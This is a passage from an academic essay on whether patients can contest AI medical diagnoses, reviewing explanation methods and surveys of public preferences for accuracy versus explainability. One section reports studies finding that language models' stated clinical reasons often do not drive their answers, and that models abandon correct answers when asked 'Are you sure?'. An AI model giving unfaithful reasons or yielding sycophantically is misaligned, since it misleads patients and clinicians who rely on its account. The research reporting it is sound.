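Ploug and Holm conclude that an explanation from these methods will only rarely affect a patient's basis for contesting a diagnosis. The patient usually suspects a problem with their own case, and the information that would settle it often has nothing to do with how the system works internally. This is hard to reconcile with their 2020 paper, in which they included the key inputs in the minimum information a patient needs for an informed challenge. If the key inputs rarely matter, requirement 8 seems unnecessary, and the remaining requirements are close to what London would accept. If they do matter and current methods cannot identify them, a hospital might have to give up its most accurate system.

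The 2025 paper's conclusion is probably too pessimistic. In one of the paper's own examples, a patient learns that a certain test result is important for the diagnosis but knows they never had the test, which is an excellent reason to contest the diagnosis. Similarly, a woman who sees a mark on her mammogram might recognise the site of an old operation.

Ribeiro and colleagues have some evidence that explanations can expose mistakes. They deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing which parts of the pictures had influenced the predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But medical errors are rarely this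 obvious. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods they tested.

Requirement 8 therefore seems worth keeping if a useful approximate explanation is enough to meet it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that using a black box may be unacceptable where an exact explanation is legally or ethically required. If Requirement 8 also required an exact explanation, Ploug and Holm could no longer promise that contestability never reduces accuracy, whatever the type of AI.

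### Can language models explain themselves?

A patient can ask a language model why it suggested one diagnosis and not another, and it will answer in plain words. But the answer is faithful only if it reflects what led to the diagnosis. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that faithfulness was the weakest part of current testing.

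Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered and named five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and reran the model. Removing a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, or 19.2% if it was a symptom. This is a problem for someone who wants to contest a diagnosis, because disproving a single stated reason would usually have left the answer unchanged. It does not prove that the reasons whose removal changed nothing were false, since a patient may have several signs that would each support the diagnosis.

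In a test close to requirement 10, the same researchers (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026, *Beyond Accuracy*) asked the six models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In one valid attempt, a model doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. In an invalid one, a model changed a man with bowel disease into a woman, but the answer stayed the same. The best model, Google's MedGemma, succeeded 63.3% of the time, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. The test may be too harsh, because the researchers used the first alternative answer as the target whether or not a small change could make it correct. Language models judged the attempts, doctors did not check them, and most of the models tested were small or old.

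Results for stronger models are mixed. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on hospital cases and found a correlation of 0.85 between the quality of their diagnoses and the quality of their reasoning. The paper says this rules out superficial pattern-matching, but a model could reach a diagnosis in one way and then write the textbook argument for it. A doctor could still check that argument against the record, which would help the patient, but the argument could hide a bias. Jiang and colleagues describe another study in which 21 frontier models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at early reasoning and listing alternatives, which requirement 9 asks for. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models reason inconsistently about clinically similar cases, so the patient with the neighbour might get a confusing answer.

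Challenging a model in conversation is not a reliable check either. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which ten language models became less accurate when asked "Are you sure?", because they changed more correct answers than incorrect ones.

Changing the input and measuring how the output changes is safer. Ploug and Holm suggested in 2020 that hospitals might test for bias in an individual case this way. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method for diagnoses, which edits clinical findings and measures how far confidence in the competing diagnoses shifts. The EU's highest court suggested something like this for credit assessments. The approach can work on an existing system without making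 it less accurate, but it is easier with a written record than with a mammogram, which has no separate findings to edit.

### Is a well-tested system enough for the individual patient?

London and Ploug both want developers to test accuracy properly and disclose the results. They disagree about whether patients may ask for more. London thinks good trial results are enough, but Ploug thinks they leave patients unable to tell whether their own diagnosis is one of the errors. Test results can sometimes help with this too. Blackman and Veerapen note that doctors can compare a patient with the people in the training data, so a young woman could object if developers had trained the system only on older women's scans.

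Anne Gerdes, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks accuracy is not enough. In *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, she warns of "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows advice that nobody understands and the patient then follows the doctor. She credits the idea to Lorenzini and colleagues. Her paper *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (2024) discusses a hypothetical system that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The system is accurate and well tested, but it gives no reasons, so the doctor cannot discuss the recommendation properly with the patient. London could reply that surgeons once had a convincing but false reason for radical mastectomy.

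Gerdes would combine testing to the standard of a randomised trial with a practical post hoc explanation, so her solution relies on the methods that Ploug and Holm doubt. She doubts that patients could use the information on Ploug and Holm's list, because even those who understand data science may lack the medical knowledge to judge a training set, and patients already have a diagnosis to take in. She thinks the list would be more useful to experts who assess systems for hospitals. She seems right about training data, but less so about requirement 8, since patients often know their own medical history better than anyone else.

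Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explainability is not always necessary. They reject black boxes that make decisions on their own, partly because patients must be able to understand and appeal a decision, but they accept black boxes as one source of advice for a doctor who can give reasons. This works as long as the doctor has reasons apart from the AI's output. If doctors come to follow the system routinely, as Ploug and Holm fear, a patient who asks for reasons will need the answers to requirements 8 to 10.

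## Do people want explanation more than accuracy?

Studies of public opinion have produced conflicting results. In Ploug's own survey, Danish adults gave explanation about four times as much weight as better performance. In two British citizens' juries, nearly everyone voted for the most accurate medical system, which gave no explanations. Much of the conflict comes from the choices researchers offered. People seem to prefer a full explanation when the system is already good, and accuracy when the alternative is a partial explanation or a poor system.

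### The Danish survey

In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) ran a conjoint survey. In these surveys, people choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature counts. Ploug's team drew six features of a medical AI from two focus groups and the existing literature. Then 1,027 Danish adults made 12 choices each, every time picking the best of three imaginary hospital systems or none of them.

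From these choices a statistical model estimates a number for each level of each feature, called a part-worth utility. Adding up a system's utilities gives its total, and people are more likely to choose a system with a higher total. Moving from no explanation to one as good as a physician's adds 1.94 to the total. Moving from "equally good" as a physician to "significantly better" adds only 0.59. The usual way to calculate a feature's weight is to divide its range by the sum of all the ranges:

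$$w_k=\frac{\max(u_k)-\min(u_k)}{\sum_j\left[\max(u_j)-\min(u_j)\right]}$$

Here *u* stands for the utilities of a feature's levels, and the sum runs over all six features.

| Feature | Least popular level | Most popular level | Range | Share of all ranges | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | System responsible (−1.900) | Physician responsible (1.900) | 3.80 | 48.1% | 46.8% |
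| Explanation | None (−0.836) | As good as a physician's (1.106) | 1.94 | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Not tested for bias (−0.602) | Tested for bias (0.602) | 1.20 | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Performance | Equal to a physician (−0.319) | Significantly better (0.267) | 0.59 | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Treatment planning (−0.123) | Diagnosis (0.123) | 0.25 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Any severity (−0.060) | Less severe only (0.060) | 0.12 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

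The published weights differ slightly from the shares because Ploug and colleagues seem to have calculated them from each feature's highest utility instead of its range. The weight for explanation would then be 1.106 divided by 4.058, the sum of the six highest utilities. The order of the features is the same either way.

Under the formula that such models normally use, the utilities suggest that a typical respondent choosing between two otherwise identical systems would take a fully explained one over an unexplained one about 87% of the time, and a significantly better one over an equally good one about 64% of the time. Performance mattered somewhat more to younger and better-educated people, but the importance of explanation did not vary significantly with age, education, illness or trust.

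Ploug and Holm later helped to repeat the survey in Singapore with 596 people. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports weights of 31.5% for responsibility, 27.7% for explainability, 15.9% for discrimination and about 9% for the quality of the system's suggestions. This makes it less likely that the Danish result is peculiar to Denmark, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the design, which was nearly the same in both surveys.

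### No system was worse than a doctor

The most important design choice was that every system in the Danish survey performed at least as well as a physician. A feature's weight depends on how far apart its levels are, so people choosing only between good and better systems may appear to care little about performance. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have raised the weight of performance. They defend the omission by arguing that health services are unlikely to introduce such systems, since staff would resist them and patients in some countries could challenge them in court.

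This defence is reasonable if the question is which of several good systems a hospital should buy. It is less convincing as a prediction of what hospitals will do, as the spread of Epic's sepsis algorithm showed. The survey is still relevant to London's argument, because the Danish respondents were often willing to give up a system that was "significantly better" than a physician for a more explainable one.

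The survey paper also assumes that full transparency conflicts with performance, at least until someone invents a better kind of AI. This is compatible with Ploug and Holm's claim that contestability does not reduce accuracy, since contestability does not require full transparency.

Holm and Ploug (2023), in *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, asked 643 Danes a simpler set of questions. Respondents rated how important five protective features were to them in eight contexts, from medical diagnosis to parking tickets, on a scale where 1 meant complete agreement that the feature was important and 5 complete disagreement. For medical diagnosis, the averages were:

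- 1.36 for a human being responsible for the decision
- 1.49 for a human being able to explain it
- 1.53 for knowing that the system does not discriminate
- 1.57 for the system performing at least as well as a human
- 1.61 for knowing that AI was involved

All five features scored better than 2 in every context, even for parking tickets. This gives some support to Ploug and Holm's minimum requirement that hospitals tell patients about the use of AI. But respondents could rate every feature as important without having to choose between them, and Holm and Ploug acknowledge that their design could not measure trade-offs.

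### Studies in which accuracy came first

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe how 36 members of the public spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing what they had heard. The jurors then voted on three systems:

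- **System A** was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- **System B** was as accurate as a human expert. People could know which variables mattered, but not how they mattered.
- **System C** was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

| Decision | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
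| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors mentioned saving lives, wasting fewer kidneys and freeing up doctors' time. One group compared receiving a kidney to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." The jurors also had reservations about AI. They wanted more explanation in the other two cases, and before the juries began, 23 of the 36 had said they were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions entirely to machines as the technology improved.

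Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports seven online studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. The researchers first asked people how important it was that an AI be explainable. Most people thought it fairly important, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. Their answers hardly changed when the researchers varied the system's accuracy from 60% to 90%.

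Two of the studies then made people choose on a slider that ran from "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to the reverse. On average people leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. But the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have chosen a compromise or leaned towards explainability. The explainable end of the slider was also "not at all accurate", which nobody would want from a doctor or a machine. Of the five decisions these studies covered, only vaccine allocation was clearly medical.

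Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 US adults and found that performance mattered most. Respondents imagined having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph, and chose between pairs of visits to a clinic. An AI that was better than a specialist raised the chance that they would choose a visit by 32.5 percentage points, compared with one that was worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present raised it by 18.4 points, training on representative data by 11.9 and approval by the US drug and device regulator by 11.1. (The paper writes these effects as percentages, but they are differences between probabilities. The clinician's presence raised the chance from about 41% to about 59%, which is a relative increase of nearly half.)

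This survey cannot show that people prefer accuracy to explanation, because explanation was not one of its six features. It does show that a feature's ranking depends on the levels tested. Improving the AI from worse than a doctor to as good as a general practitioner accounted for 19.1 of the 32.5 points for performance. Without the worse-than-a-doctor level, performance would have had a range of only 13.4 points, and the clinician's presence would have ranked first, much as physician responsibility did in Denmark.

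The same caution applies to a review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, which covers 27 studies of this type. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 medical uses examined, but fewer than half of the studies included explainability. Zhang and colleagues also warn that some studies gave accuracy a much wider range than other features. In one, accuracy ran from 60% to 100%, while the time to a diagnosis varied by only half an hour.

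### Why the results differ

The lack of a performance level worse than a doctor's explains part of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain the juries' votes. If jurors had only wanted to avoid a bad system, they could have chosen system B, which matched human experts and gave a partial explanation. Almost all of them instead chose system C, which gave no explanation.

The Danish utilities give a rough idea of how Danes would have voted on the same choice. A system that is as good as a physician but less explainable, like system B, scores −0.59. A system that is significantly better but gives no explanation, like system C, scores −0.57. The scores are almost equal because most of the value Danes placed on explanation (1.38 of the 1.94) came from getting one as good as a physician's rather than a worse one. Jurors could get a full explanation only from system A, which was less accurate than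 an expert. The two studies' results therefore differ much less than the weights of 27.3% and 6.6% alone would indicate, although an even split is still far from 31 votes to 5.

A survey of 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries fits this pattern (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*). One question offered a choice between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decisions were clearly comprehensible and one with "a higher accuracy" whose decisions were not. Of those who answered, 70.2% chose the comprehensible AI. However, the question described that AI as highly accurate too, and did not say how much accuracy patients would lose by choosing it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes dermatology surveys with a similar result, in which patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and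 accuracy 20.6%.

Several other differences could explain why the jurors favoured accuracy so strongly. One is how the researchers described accuracy. Danish respondents had to guess whether "significantly better" meant two extra correct diagnoses in a hundred or twenty. Ploug and colleagues avoided percentages because they can be hard to understand and may suggest false precision. The jury organisers gave each system a set level of accuracy, which they chose to make the options clearly different, not to match real systems. This could have made the benefit of system C seem larger and more certain.

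The jurors also had five days to think, while the Danes read a short introduction. Discussion may have persuaded jurors that an explanation would do little for a stroke patient, but van der Veer and colleagues report no earlier vote on the same systems, so it is impossible to tell how many changed their minds. The witnesses may also have influenced the jurors. In the medical cases, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could speak for the people affected. In the other cases, they were people who would use the system, such as recruiters.

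Stroke is also an emergency, in which a patient may be unable to take in an explanation and a delay can be fatal. But urgency can't fully explain the jurors' preference for system C, which was even stronger for kidneys, where they thought speed mattered less. The lottery comparison suggests a better explanation for the kidney vote, which is that jurors were thinking of a patient who had been matched with a kidney and had little reason to object. A patient the system passed over would have more reason to ask why, and one juror did complain that there would be "no recourse when something goes wrong".

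Finally, the juries did not treat a doctor's responsibility as a separate feature. Jurors thought a doctor's job included telling patients about a kidney decision and answering their questions, so some may have felt that the system itself did not need to explain anything. In the Danish survey, some systems bore the final responsibility, which could make an explanation seem more necessary. No study has tested this by varying responsibility in the juries' choice. But the most consistent finding in this research is probably that people want a doctor involved. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 72.9% wanted physicians and AI to diagnose together, with the physician deciding, and only 4.4% wanted AI to diagnose alone.

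### What preferences can settle

None of these studies measured whether people want to contest a diagnosis. The closest evidence is that some jurors thought explainable systems would make it easier to challenge unfair decisions. The Danish survey measured explanation only by comparison with a physician's, and Ploug and colleagues accept that this gives little information about what kind of explanation people want. Someone might want an explanation to feel reassured, to look after their health better or to check for a mistake, and only the last clearly supports effective contestation.

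Ploug and colleagues suggest that their results favour broad transparency, covering bias tests and responsibility as well as the reasons for a diagnosis. This goes a little further than the data, because respondents preferred systems tested for discrimination, and a person can want a hospital to use such a system without wanting to read about the tests.

Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that preferences cannot decide policy alone, because ethical, legal, professional and political concerns matter too. They think preferences should still count because respect for autonomy supports letting people pursue their own interests, and because elected governments should represent what the public wants. The surveys can show that the public cares about more than performance, and the juries can show that it doesn't always put explanation first. But if patients have a right to protect themselves from a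 misdiagnosis, they keep it even if most other people would rather have a more accurate system. Public demand for explanations also would not show that explanations make patients healthier, which is what London would want to know.

van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision might go against their preferences and interests, particularly if it made the best systems unusable. That is a good argument against requiring hospitals to choose system B. It has less force against Ploug and Holm, who would let a hospital use system C if patients could get the information they need to contest its decisions. The jurors did not vote on that option.
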